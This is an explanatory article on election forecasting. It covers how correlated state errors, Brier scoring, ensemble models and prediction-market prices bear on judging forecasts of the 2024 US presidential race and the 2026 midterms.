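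Now suppose that all seven states share a single error. Trump wins all seven when the error exceeds 1.0 point in his favour, enough to flip Wisconsin and Michigan, which happens 42% of the time. Harris wins all seven when it exceeds 2.1 points in her favour, enough to flip Arizona, which happens 33% of the time. One candidate therefore sweeps the seven states 75% of the time. The race is still nearly even, because the winner of Pennsylvania becomes president and Harris wins Pennsylvania 52% of the time.

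Real models fall between these extremes because states share part of their error. In Silver's simulations, Trump swept all seven swing states in 20% of runs and Harris did in 14%, the two most common outcomes for those states. The actual map, with Trump winning 312 electoral votes and no surprises in the other states, was the most common overall but came up in only 6% of runs.

Silver presented this as a success, and it is decent evidence for the way his model linked the states. A Trump sweep was about twenty times as likely in his model as it would have been if the states' results were independent. But it is not evidence that 50% was the right win probability, because a model with the same links that gave Trump a 65% chance would have made his sweep even more likely.

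### A track record against a coin

Ten weeks before the vote, three political scientists had argued that nobody would be able to grade these win probabilities for a very long time. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, asked how many elections a good forecaster needs to build a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. (Sean Westwood also led the study of win probabilities and turnout.)

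Their first calculation compares a forecaster with a coin flip, counting only whether each named the winner. It generously assumes that the forecaster's skill never changes and that each election is independent of the last. FiveThirtyEight named the winner in three of the four elections from 2008 to 2020, so the calculation uses a forecaster who is right 75% of the time. In any one election, the probability that the forecaster is right and the coin wrong is 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5%. The probability that only the coin is right is 12.5%, and they tie the other half of the time. After four elections, the probability that the forecaster has the better record is only 66%. It takes 24 elections, or 96 years, to reach 95%.

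| Forecaster names the winner | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The second calculation scores the probabilities themselves, using the Brier score. It assumes that every election has a favourite whose true chance of winning is 89%, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Biden in 2020. A perfect forecaster, who says 89% each time, needs 7 elections (28 years) to have a 95% chance of a better record than a rival who always says 50%. Against a rival who always says 85%, the perfect forecaster needs 2,588 years.

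That last number is easy to check. When the favourite wins, the forecaster who said 89% gains 0.0104 on the one who said 85%. When the favourite loses, the forecaster who said 89% loses 0.0696 to the other. The two forecasters tie if favourites win 87% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts. The true rate is 89%, so the perfect forecaster is ahead only when the observed rate is within 2 points of the true rate or above it. Estimating a rate to within 2 points takes about 650 elections.

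Grimmer and colleagues report the same waiting times for telling forecasters apart whether they use squared error (the Brier score) or absolute error, the plain gap between forecast and outcome. This looks like a mistake. On absolute error, the forecaster who says 89% beats the one who says 85% whenever favourites win more than half the time, and the difference would show within a few elections. But a forecaster who said 100% would beat them both, because absolute error rewards exaggeration, so the Brier results are the ones to rely on.

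### Why fifty states are not fifty tests

A presidential election also produces a result in every state, which seems to offer a way out. Grimmer and colleagues show why it mostly doesn't. Suppose a forecaster calls N states in each of T elections. Let σ² be the variance of a single call (right or wrong), and let ρ be the correlation between calls in the same year, so that ρ is high if a forecaster who misses one state tends to miss others too. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

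σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T.

More states shrink the first term. The second term has no N in it, so only more elections can shrink it.

If a forecaster calls 90% of states correctly and the states are independent, one 50-state election measures that accuracy with a standard error of about 4 points. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error is 14 points, and the 50 states carry as much information as about five independent ones. Scoring 3,000 counties instead, at the same correlation, would reduce the standard error only to 13 points. In practice counties would help even less, because neighbouring counties share more of their errors than states do.

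The formula is generous because it treats all states as equally hard to call, though a correct call in a safe state such as Wyoming is little evidence of skill. The national winner also depends on a weighted sum of state results, so a forecaster can do better than a rival on the average state but worse on the presidency.

To see how far state results help in a realistic case, the three political scientists treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drew 1,000 elections from it, or 4,000 years' worth. They then timed how long that model would take to separate itself from others published for 2020 and from FiveThirtyEight's own 2016 forecast. These are the waits in years:

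| Rival forecast | Brier score across states | Error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 56 | 156 |
| The Cycle | 68 | 2,612 |
| The Economist | 84 | over 4,000 |
| PredictIt (a betting exchange) | 88 | 176 |

State-by-state scores cut the time needed to grade presidential forecasts from millennia to decades. That is still longer than most forecasters' careers, and the estimate comes from simulations in which the parties, polls and voters never change.

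### Gelman's reply

The first of these calculations has a serious weakness because it ignores how confident a forecast was. It counts FiveThirtyEight's 71% for Clinton in 2016 as wrong, just as it would count 99%, although Trump's win was much stronger evidence against a 99% forecast. The method works even worse for 2024. Because of twelve extra simulations, Silver's forecast would count as a call for Harris, and therefore as a failure. Even a perfect forecaster would name the winner of truly even races only about half the time, the same as a coin toss.

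Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, objected that a coin flip looks competitive with forecasts only because recent elections have been close. Forecasters predict margins as well as winners. A model built on the economy and past votes had the Republicans well ahead in 1984 and the Democrats ahead in 1996, when flipping a coin would have been ridiculous. He proposed grading forecasts by how close they come to the vote margin.

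Grimmer and his co-authors replied that a forecaster who had been right 85% of the time since 1980 would not be clearly better than a coin flip until 2028. Their reply used the same win-or-lose scoring that Gelman had objected to. Morris, responding for 538, pointed out that a coin-flipper would also get Wyoming and Connecticut wrong half the time. He suggested a tougher benchmark, a pundit who assumes each state will vote roughly as it did last time, and said he would find losing to that pundit more troubling.

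Gelman is right about the coin, but margins are much less useful for telling serious forecasters apart. In 2020 The Economist put the standard deviation of its error in Biden's vote share at about 2 percentage points, and FiveThirtyEight put its own at about 3. If one of these figures was correct, it would take between 30 and 37 elections, depending on which, for it to have a 95% chance of fitting the actual errors better than the other. Gelman accepts the general point, writing that data can rule out a 99% forecast but cannot distinguish between reasonable ones.

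Grimmer and colleagues compared poll-based forecasts of the two-party vote with older academic forecasts based on fundamentals. The poll-based forecasts were more accurate in 2008 and 2012 and less accurate in 2016 and 2020. Over the four elections, they missed by an average of 0.9 points, and the fundamentals forecasts missed by 1.0. The comparison slightly favors the fundamentals forecasts, because their figure for each year averages at least ten models, whose errors partly cancel, while the poll-based forecasts are not averaged.

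The remaining disagreement is about whether to publish forecasts at all. Grimmer and colleagues think that forecasts do known harm for no demonstrated benefit, and that nobody can tell whether a model's daily movements are any more real than a television pundit's opinions. Their evidence of harm includes the game in which voting cost $1, which is weaker evidence than they imply. Gelman answers that people will combine the polls one way or another, so someone may as well do it properly.

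### Borrowing evidence from Congress

Congressional elections allow forecasts to be tested faster. In describing his 2026 midterm model, Silver counts around 500 House, Senate and governors' races in each midterm year. He says their results are less correlated than those of states in a presidential race because the candidates differ. If the correlation were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the variance formula would make 500 races equivalent to about 19 independent ones, compared with five for the states. Many of those seats are safe, so the actual gain is smaller.

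FiveThirtyEight's record on such races is reasonable, and its errors were on the cautious side, as in its political forecasts overall. In the 2018 midterms, candidates given about a 60% chance won roughly 70 to 75% of their races. Silver said the 2022 forecasts had "a pretty good year" (quoted in Political Wire's *How the Midterm Forecasts Performed*, 2023) and blamed pundits for the widespread belief that a Republican wave was coming.

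Morris set a test of this kind for 538 in advance. He expected underdogs to win 14 of the 66 House seats he rated as competitive, and wrote that he aimed to estimate probabilities correctly rather than to pick winners. The test is loose because, even if the races were independent, anywhere from about 8 to 20 upsets would be consistent with good calibration, and errors shared across races widen that range.

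Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill at forecasting congressional races carries over to presidential ones, and Silver's description of his models gives them some support. By election day, his presidential model relies almost entirely on polls, while his congressional model gives about equal weight to polls and other information such as fundraising and incumbency. Good House forecasts are therefore weak evidence about the presidential formula, but better evidence about the forecaster's habits, such as whether he allows for enough error.

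### The end of FiveThirtyEight

ABC News closed FiveThirtyEight on 5 March 2025, four months after the election and before these questions could be settled. The closure was part of a round of cuts that eliminated about 200 jobs across Disney, according to Baragona and Liddell (2025), *ABC News staffers ‘crying and upset’ amid sweeping layoffs that gutted GMA3*. Columbia Journalism Review's *Super Model* (2025) called it "a slow and staggered end", since about two-thirds of the staff had gone in 2023. The last 15 employees learned of the closure from a Wall Street Journal report the evening before, according to the media newsletter Status, and the network's president gave them no reason. In May 2026 ABC cut off access to the site's archive of articles, which makes the longest public record in American election forecasting harder for outsiders to check.

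FiveThirtyEight's former staff continued their work elsewhere. Silver had kept the rights to his models, and some of the code in the 2026 version dates from 2010. Morris founded the newsletter Strength In Numbers and, with Katie Marriner, FiftyPlusOne (50+1), which publishes polling averages and forecasts. In *Notes on building an independent media and polling ecosystem in 2026*, Morris (2026) reported that his newsletter had grown from about 7,000 readers to over 72,000 in little more than a year. He contrasted this with a 27% fall in Silver's paid subscriptions, which he attributed to Silver's reliance on the three months before an election. Morris's newsletter commissions original polls year-round.

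In October 2026 the cable channel MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, began using FiftyPlusOne's averages and forecasts in its midterm coverage. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne to power MS NOW’s midterm election coverage*, promised the channel's audience an interactive tool for seeing how different polling errors would change the forecast.

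## The 2026 US midterms: combining models and scoring them

On 3 November 2026 American voters filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 35 of the 100 in the Senate. Democrats needed only a few gains to take the House. They needed four to take the Senate, because the Republican vice president breaks ties there. The final odds below come from *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) and *Who will win the midterms?* (Stanton, 2026).

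| Forecaster | Democrats win the House | Democrats win the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket (prediction market) | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi (prediction market) | 94% | 75.5% |
| The Economist | 92% to 94% | about 50% |
| Split Ticket | 92% to 93% | below 79% |
| VoteHub | 89% | 52% to 64% |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 65% |

Morris gave only a rank for Split Ticket's Senate forecast and only a range that includes VoteHub's score, so the table shows what the rank and range imply. All eight had much the same polls available.

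### How each forecaster combined its sources

FiftyPlusOne, Morris's site, built three models of every race and combined them into a single forecast, called an ensemble. FiftyPlusOne explained at the launch that the polls model averages each race's polls, gives older ones less weight and corrects for pollsters who consistently favour one party. Most House districts never get a public poll, so the model estimates what one would find from the district's past presidential vote and the generic ballot, the standard national question about which party people will support for Congress. The fundamentals model relies mainly on how the seat voted in the last two presidential elections, gives smaller roles to incumbency, experience and fundraising, and uses no polls. The ratings model converts three expert handicappers' ratings, such as "Lean Democratic", into expected margins.

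The ensemble gives more weight to models that have been more accurate and are less uncertain about the race in question. As a simplified example, suppose the polls model puts a Democrat 4 points ahead with a typical error (σ) of 5 points, the fundamentals put her 2 points behind with σ at 6, and the ratings put her 1 point ahead with σ at 10. Weighting each by 1/σ² gives the polls 51% of the weight, the fundamentals 36% and the ratings 13%, for a combined lead of about 1.5 points. If nobody had polled the district and σ for the polls model were 10, its weight would fall to 21% and the forecast would be roughly tied. By election day, FiftyPlusOne's House forecast is typically about half polls, 40% fundamentals and 10% ratings.

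Readers can switch between versions of FLIPR, the model behind Silver Bulletin. "Lite" uses only polls, "Classic" adds fundamentals, and "Deluxe", the default, adds ratings from the same three handicappers. Nate Silver finds that these experts rank races well against one another but tend to assume a neutral national mood until late in the campaign. According to Silver Bulletin, their ratings in early August implied a national Democratic lead of about 2 points, when the rest of the model put it at about 7. FLIPR would then move the ratings 5 points towards the Democrats before using them, so that they affect only the differences between races. The ratings get about a sixth of the weight in congressional races that have polls. In recent elections, Deluxe has typically called only one or two more races correctly than Classic, out of about 500.

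According to its *2026 Forecast Methodology*, Decision Desk HQ (DDHQ) averages the estimates of three machine-learning algorithms, each of which predicts a race's margin from data such as the past presidential vote, the generic ballot and campaign money. It then blends in the race's polls, with more weight the more polls there are, and after that the prices on Polymarket and Kalshi, with more weight the more trading there has been.

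Split Ticket and the magazine The Argument started their forecast with individual answers to the magazine's monthly surveys. They measured how far each demographic group had swung since the presidential election and applied those swings to the likely electorate in every district (The Argument, *Split Ticket 2026 Midterms Model*, 2026). They blended the result with polling averages and a statistical model trained on the last four elections. In The Economist's median simulation, Democrats won 235 House seats and 51 Senate seats.

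### What an average adds

Suppose one model has a candidate 6 points ahead, another has her 2 points behind, and she wins by 1. The errors are 5 and 3 points, and their squares average 17. The average forecast is a 2-point lead, which is wrong by 1 point, so its squared error is 1. The reduction of 16 is the square of the 4 points between each forecast and their average. For any set of equally weighted forecasts, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance, which measures how much they disagree. If both models had forecast a 6-point lead, averaging them would not have reduced the error.

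An average of forecasts can score lower than the best individual forecast. The election site Call the Map ran a prediction game for its readers, and its *Prediction game results* (2026) gives provisional scores for 473 of the 489 races. The average of all 54 entries scored 225 points, compared with 218 for the site's own forecast and 251 for the winner.

Models that disagree before an election may still share an error that can be seen only afterwards. The table uses three models, each with a standard deviation (σ) of 6 points, whose combined forecast puts a candidate 3 points ahead.

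| Correlation between the models' errors | σ of the average (points) | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 70% |
| 1 | 6.0 | 69% |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the second and third models add almost nothing. A forecaster who assumed independent errors would publish 81% when the right figure was 70%.

The 2026 ensembles all had overlapping parts. FiftyPlusOne calls its three models independent, but it also acknowledges that the handicappers look at much of the same data and may react to forecasts. In a district without polls, its polls model and its fundamentals model both use the same presidential vote. DDHQ's three algorithms were trained on the same races from 2016 to 2024, so averaging them reduces the errors peculiar to each one but cannot correct a fault in the data. Split Ticket adjusted its surveys to match the average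 of generic-ballot polls, then blended them with more polls from VoteHub, which published a rival forecast.

Market prices are the most disputed input. DDHQ treats them as an independent signal that may contain information the polls lack. FiftyPlusOne leaves them out because traders read the forecasts, so a model that uses prices is partly using its own output. Silver has a similar worry about expert ratings. Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, argued in September that the markets mostly agreed with the polls and did not seem to add much. If so, adding prices to a poll-based model gives the polls more weight while appearing to confirm them.

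Forecasters therefore have to estimate the shared error separately and add it back. FiftyPlusOne ran its whole ensemble on every election since 2006, using only the data available at the time, and recorded about 100,000 errors, one for each seat each week. Another model splits these errors into parts that affect the whole country, one chamber, one region, one state, a group of similar districts, or a single race. Each of the 40,000 simulations draws a value for every part, so if the polls are 3 points too Democratic nationally in one simulation, every seat shifts together. The 100,000 errors come from only about ten elections, however, which leaves little data for estimating the national part. FiftyPlusOne allows for this by giving large misses a higher probability than a normal distribution would.

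FLIPR has a similar structure, with errors for the country, each state, each race and groups of voters such as Hispanics or Catholics. DDHQ's simulation has only one shared factor, which is national, so it has no built-in way to produce a polling miss concentrated in the Midwest.

Shared error also makes the results in the two chambers correlated. When FiftyPlusOne launched its forecast in August, it gave Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House and a 55% chance of winning the Senate. If the chambers were independent, Democrats would have a 47% chance of winning both and a 7% chance of winning neither. In the simulations, those chances were 53% and 12%.

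### How the forecasters worded their odds

FiftyPlusOne was the most careful about what its number meant. *Election forecast* (2026), the launch article that gave the 85%, warned, "None of this is a prediction that Democrats will win." It presented the figure as an answer to how often a party with similar polls had gone on to win. It also defined the event, which in the Senate meant 51 seats, unless an independent won in Nebraska, Montana, Idaho or South Dakota. The method article adds that the model would be broken if its 70% favourites won every time.

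Others used stronger language for similar odds. Silver and McKown-Dawson (2026) called their output a "prediction" in the subtitle of *FLIPR 2026 midterm election forecast*. The Argument (2026) wrote that the race for the House "isn't even close", citing an 86% chance for the Democrats, which left the Republicans about one chance in seven. The Economist's write-up, as quoted by Grayzel in *A Very Sound Midterm Forecast*, opened by listing the president's party losing the House alongside the sun rising in the east. DDHQ described its figures as "estimates under uncertainty rather than definitive predictions", but only in the last paragraph of a technical document. Newsweek's election-day round-up reported what six major forecasters "predict", so its readers would not have seen the distinction that FiftyPlusOne and DDHQ drew.

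### The result and the seat forecasts

Democrats won both chambers by more than the forecasters expected. On 4 December they had 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173 (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Two Louisiana districts were still to hold runoffs on 12 December, and Minnesota was due to certify a recount on 8 December (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). In the Senate, Democrats reached 56 seats, including two independents who sit with them, when the Associated Press called Alaska two weeks after the vote (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

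Democrats won 260 House seats, compared with The Economist's median forecast of 235 and DDHQ's forecast of 241. In the Senate, The Economist's median simulation had Republicans narrowly holding Alaska, Kansas and Iowa, but Democrats won all three. FiftyPlusOne's August forecast gave Democrats a range of 211 to 253 House seats and 47 to 55 Senate seats, and both results were just above these ranges. These errors largely had the same cause, a national swing that raised the Democratic total in both chambers.

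The seat forecasts also help explain why the House odds differed. DDHQ expected more Democratic seats than The Economist did but gave Democrats a lower chance of a majority, which is possible only if its range of outcomes was wider. If each forecast was a bell curve centred on its expected number of seats, the standard deviation must be about 11 seats for The Economist and about 24 for DDHQ to match their published chances of reaching 218. The chance of 260 seats or more is then between 1% and 2% for The Economist and about 22% for DDHQ. The real distributions may not be bell-shaped, but the gap is so large that DDHQ probably gave the landslide that occurred a much better chance than The Economist did, even though DDHQ came last in the ranking of House odds.

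### FiftyPlusOne's scorecard

Morris published his comparison on 5 November, when many close races were still uncalled. He was grading his own model against its competitors, on a site that sells subscriptions and data. According to the headline, FiftyPlusOne came first in the House and second in the Senate, but across all six of his accuracy measures it came second to Silver Bulletin.

For control of the House, FiftyPlusOne had a Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.0003, Silver Bulletin 0.0016, Polymarket 0.003, Kalshi 0.004 and DDHQ 0.026. For the Senate, Silver Bulletin had the lowest score, 0.032, followed by FiftyPlusOne with 0.043, Polymarket with 0.056 and Kalshi with 0.060. DDHQ, VoteHub and The Economist scored between 0.13 and 0.23.

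Morris told readers that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0, which is wrong. His own example of calibration was events with a 66% chance that happen 66% of the time. Those forecasts score 0.34² when the event happens and 0.66² when it doesn't, so the average is

0.66 × 0.116 + 0.34 × 0.436 = 0.224.

FiftyPlusOne's Brier score of 0.0003 is what a forecast of about 98% gets when the favourite wins. The score would have been about 0.96 if the Republicans had held the House, and calibrated 98% forecasts average about 0.02. Before the launch, FiftyPlusOne checked its calibration on past elections and found that candidates it gave a 75% chance won about 82% of the time, so its race forecasts were slightly too cautious.

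The Democrats' House win is only weak evidence that FiftyPlusOne's 98% was a better forecast than DDHQ's 84%. The win was 1.17 times as likely under FiftyPlusOne's forecast, so someone who had trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour FiftyPlusOne by about 54 to 46. FiftyPlusOne's score was 0.025 better than DDHQ's, but it would have been 0.255 worse if the Democrats had lost, so one such loss would cancel the gain from ten wins. The Senate result is a little more informative, because it was 1.6 times as likely under Silver Bulletin's 82% as under The Economist's even odds. But it came from the same night and much the same national swing, so it isn't a fully independent second test. Morris himself wrote that very small differences in method could have put any of the outlets first.

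The record of polling errors is better evidence on whether 98% was too high. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, wrote on election day that Democrats needed to win the national vote by about 4 points to take half the House seats, and that forecasters expected them to lead by about 8.8. Democrats would fall short only if the polls overstated their lead by almost 5 points. In 2020 the polls overstated it by about 4. If the error follows a bell curve, 98% implies a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, which would make an error as large as 2020's rare. But polls have been more accurate in recent midterms, and in 2022 the RealClearPolitics average was within half a point of the result. The forecast probability depends more on which of these elections the forecaster treats as typical than on anything in the ensemble.

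Morris also reports that from 1 August to election day, FiftyPlusOne's forecast of House control scored better than Kalshi's on all 95 days and better than Polymarket's on 93, and that its Senate forecast beat both markets every day. Each chamber's daily scores all depend on the same outcome. Democrats won, so whichever forecast gave them the higher chance on a given day scored better, and Morris himself calls the higher number "the better one". By the standard FiftyPlusOne set in August, a higher number is better only if it was closer to the true chance. He also reports that the model averaged 89% for the House from late May, higher than both markets, but it went public only on 3 August, so readers never saw the first two months of those forecasts.

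### Scoring race by race

The individual races provide hundreds of results. Modellers and market operators were already competing for credit. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, wrote a long post about his industry's role in forecasting the election, and Nate Silver answered "Give me a break" (Boniello, 2026, *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*).

The New York Times scored the race forecasts itself. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes the newspaper's conclusion that the markets did no better than the forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better near election day, when forecasts and polls were out of date. Morris, who founded FiftyPlusOne, reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026) that the newspaper ranked his site first over the whole campaign. He accepts that the markets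 beat it on individual races in the final days. The newspaper's ranking is stronger support for FiftyPlusOne than Morris's own scorecard, because an outsider did the scoring and used many races. Morris replied that early forecasts matter most, since campaigns and investors are still deciding where to put their money. That is a fair point for campaigns and investors, but most of the public sees a forecast close to the vote.

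McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, compared forecasts from the day before the election in 415 House districts. Polymarket scored 0.0249 and FLIPR 0.0285. To see whether the gap of 0.0036 could be luck, he resampled the districts 100,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. The gap was about 1.5 standard errors, which he called an advantage but not a decisive one.

Even that may overstate the evidence. The two forecasts had almost identical scores in 289 of the districts, because most seats are safe and forecasters all give the favourite close to 100%. Summed over the 415 districts, the gap in squared error is only 1.5, and a single district can contribute as much as 1. The three districts with the largest differences were all in North Carolina. McClure's redrawing treats each district as a separate test, so it doesn't account for the possibility that one error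 about North Carolina caused several of those differences. Sixteen races were still missing, and races called late are usually close, which is where forecasts differ most.

The Superforecasters scored better than Polymarket on the 2026 Senate races. Good Judgment, the company that pools their estimates, gives that name to people with strong forecasting records. It scored forecasts for 16 races as of 2 November, and its forecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, according to its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Like Morris, the company was scoring its own forecasts. About two-fifths of the gap comes from Iowa, where the Superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. They also gave the Democrats better chances in Ohio (85% against 74%), Michigan (84% against 75%) and Kansas (55% against 53%), and the Democrats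 won all four states. If one national swing produced these results, they are not four separate successes. Anyone who gave the Democrats a few points more than Polymarket did, for whatever reason, would have scored better in the same four states, and worse in all of them if the swing had gone the other way.

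## Prediction-market odds in the news, 2024 to 2026

By 2026 prediction-market prices were a regular part of American election coverage, often shown on the same screen as the polls. They come from exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The best known are Kalshi, which the federal futures regulator supervises, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms. Broadcasters usually report the price as a percentage, so a contract trading at 62 cents becomes a 62% chance. That is a reasonable first approximation, but the price also depends on who is trading, how much they trade and what trading costs them.

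### From 62 cents to 62%

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, takes the example of the evening of 5 November 2024, when contracts on the US presidential election traded near 62 cents. Such a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer at 62 cents therefore gains 38 cents or loses 62. If the chance of the event is p, the expected profit in cents is

38p − 62(1 − p) = 100p − 62,

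which is zero when p is 62%. People who think the chance is higher should buy and people who think it is lower should sell, so the price settles where the two sides balance. Ballotpedia's *Prediction markets approach $200 million in settled contracts* explains a 55-cent contract to its readers in this way, as a 55% chance, and adds that prices guarantee nothing.

Trading fees make the price a slightly less precise estimate of probability. Kalshi's published fee is 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars per contract, where p is the price, or about 1.6 cents at a price of 62 cents. After the fee, a buyer can expect a profit only if the chance is above 63.6%, and someone who takes the other side at 38 cents can expect one only if it is below 60.4%. Anyone whose estimate is between those figures has no reason to trade, so the price could stay at 62 cents while informed opinion moved by three points.

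The displayed probability is much less precise in quiet markets. If the best offer to buy is 57 cents and the best offer to sell is 67, the screen might show the midpoint or the last trade, which could be a day old. Many congressional markets are quiet. *Most Americans oppose election betting* (Sataua, 2026) reports that 80% of Polymarket's markets on the 2026 congressional races had fewer than 100 accounts trading. The figure comes from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research and advocacy group, whose *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that 1% of accounts produced 68% of the trading volume. One person can hold several accounts, so trading may be even more concentrated.

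The price also gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose one trader has $8,000 and puts the chance at 68%, while twenty others have $100 each and put it at 38%. If everyone trades in proportion to their wealth and to the gap between their estimate and the price, the price settles at

0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 38 = 62 cents,

although the average opinion among the 21 traders is 39%. Vincent, in *The Media Needs to Dig Deeper Into the Value Claims*, argues for this reason that "chance" is a misleading word for a market price. But weighting by wealth doesn't make 62% a worse forecast than 39%. If the rich trader became rich by being right about elections, it is probably a better one.

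Some people trade for reasons other than their estimate of the odds. A business that would suffer under one candidate may buy that candidate's contract as insurance, even at a price it thinks too high. Other people enjoy betting on long shots, which raises the price of the outsider and lowers the price of the favourite. The wait for the payout also affects the price. If interest rates are 4% and the exchange pays no interest, a contract with a 98% chance of paying $1 in a year is worth about 94 cents today.

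The contract's wording defines the event being forecast. Three days after Israel's October 2026 election, traders on both exchanges still disagreed about who the next prime minister would be, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026). Winning the most votes is a different event from becoming prime minister, because coalition talks follow the vote. US Senate contracts have a similar difficulty with independents, and a caption like "Democrats win the Senate" has no room to explain how the contract counts them.

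### Whether prices match results

Le tested the usual reading on a very large scale, using 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. He fitted a slope b that describes how prices relate to results. If there is no general lean towards "yes" or "no", the corrected probability for a price p is

p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b).

A slope of 1 leaves the price unchanged. A slope above 1 means that prices were too close to 50%, so favourites won more often than their prices implied, while a slope below 1 means that prices were too extreme. For political contracts between two days and a week from closing, Le estimated a slope of 1.83 on Kalshi, which converts a price of 62 cents into a probability of 71%. In his example, a 70-cent political contract a week from closing becomes 83%.

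Applying his Kalshi slopes to a 62-cent contract gives quite different answers for different subjects and times:

| Time until the contract closes | Politics | Sport | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 66% | 63% | 58% |
| 12 to 24 hours | 67% | 63% | 61% |
| 2 days to a week | 71% | 62% | 64% |
| Over a month | 70% | 70% | 66% |

Sports prices were close to right in the last week before the event, but earlier prices were too close to 50%. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days, perhaps because traders overreact when a forecast mentions a storm. Political prices were too close to 50% at nearly every time horizon, and the same pattern appeared on Polymarket. Le suggests that strong convictions on both sides keep political prices near the middle, but he can't distinguish this from other explanations with his data.

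Political prices had the worst calibration of the six subjects he studied but the best Brier score, 0.119, compared with 0.185 for sport. This happened because traders separated likely winners from likely losers very well but set prices too close to 50%.

The figure of 1.83 is unsuitable as a universal correction, though. Many trades concern the same event, and allowing for this made Le's standard errors about 50 times larger. Roughly half of the variation among his slopes was noise. Electoral college contracts showed the strongest pull towards 50%, but those results come from one presidential race, because Kalshi was not allowed to list election contracts until October 2024. The traders' favourite won that race, and if he had lost, the same prices would have looked much better calibrated.

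### Markets against models in 2024

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, make the strongest case for the markets. They used anonymised trading records that Kalshi supplied, and compared daily prices with the poll-based models from 7 October 2024 to election day. These are the average Brier scores for the presidential race:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
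|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 |
| Betfair (British betting exchange) | 0.176 |
| UK bookmakers | 0.179 |
| Kalshi | 0.185 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 |
| The Economist | 0.252 |

Every market scored better than every model. Kalshi also scored better than The Economist and FiveThirtyEight in all seven swing states, and slightly better than FiveThirtyEight over nineteen Senate races (0.090 against 0.094, where lower is better). *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues, 2025) also concluded that Polymarket outperformed the polls in 2024, particularly in the swing states.

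Crane and Strumpf call the result decisive, which is too strong for the presidential race because the thirty daily scores all depend on one outcome. The larger markets gave Trump 57 to 60% on average and the models gave him 50 to 51%, so his win was only about 1.2 times as likely under the markets' figures as under the models'. If Harris had won, the models would have beaten the markets by a slightly larger margin than the one by which they lost.

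The same objection applies to their test of profit. They imagined a trader who believed Silver's model and bought one Kalshi contract a day on whichever side the model favoured. The trader would have lost 92 cents of every dollar staked, but nearly all of those bets were the same bet on Harris.

House districts were the exception. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 of them six days before the vote, and these drew $236,000 in total, an average of less than $10,000 each. FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 on these districts and Kalshi 0.241, and Kalshi did better in only four of the 24. Crane and Strumpf think there was too little money at stake to attract well-informed traders, but accept that the sample is too small to rule out chance. By 10 August 2026, people had already bet $133 million on that year's congressional races, more than on the 2024 ones, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's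 *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

Their evidence is better on a different complaint, that bettors are too unlike voters for their prices to be trusted. Of Kalshi's election traders in 2024, 86% were men and half were under 30. But their bets didn't match the politics of their home areas. The trading volume came from areas where on average only 28% had voted Republican, yet 60% of it backed Republicans. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris. Among those who made more than 100 trades, who supplied 93% of the volume, the side they took had no connection with their home area's politics.

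This supports an old idea in the field that a few active, unsentimental traders set the price while everyone else backs their own side. It also affects how to interpret the figures on concentrated trading, because volume was already concentrated in 2024, when Kalshi's presidential prices did well. Limits on stakes may even harm accuracy. Vincent describes the $500 limit at the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, as a safeguard, but PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, had the worst score of any market in 2024. That score covers a single outcome, though, and mostly reflects PredictIt's lower price for Trump.

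### The favourites that lost in 2026

In the last week of October 2026, journalists reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Le's. The Wall Street Journal reported that candidates whose chances had been as high as 90% had lost in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. El-Balad's *Betting Markets Overrate Favorites in Midterm Election Predictions* (2026) reports that an NBC News analysis found bettors too confident in the favourites in competitive primaries, but this short summary gives neither the method nor the list of races.

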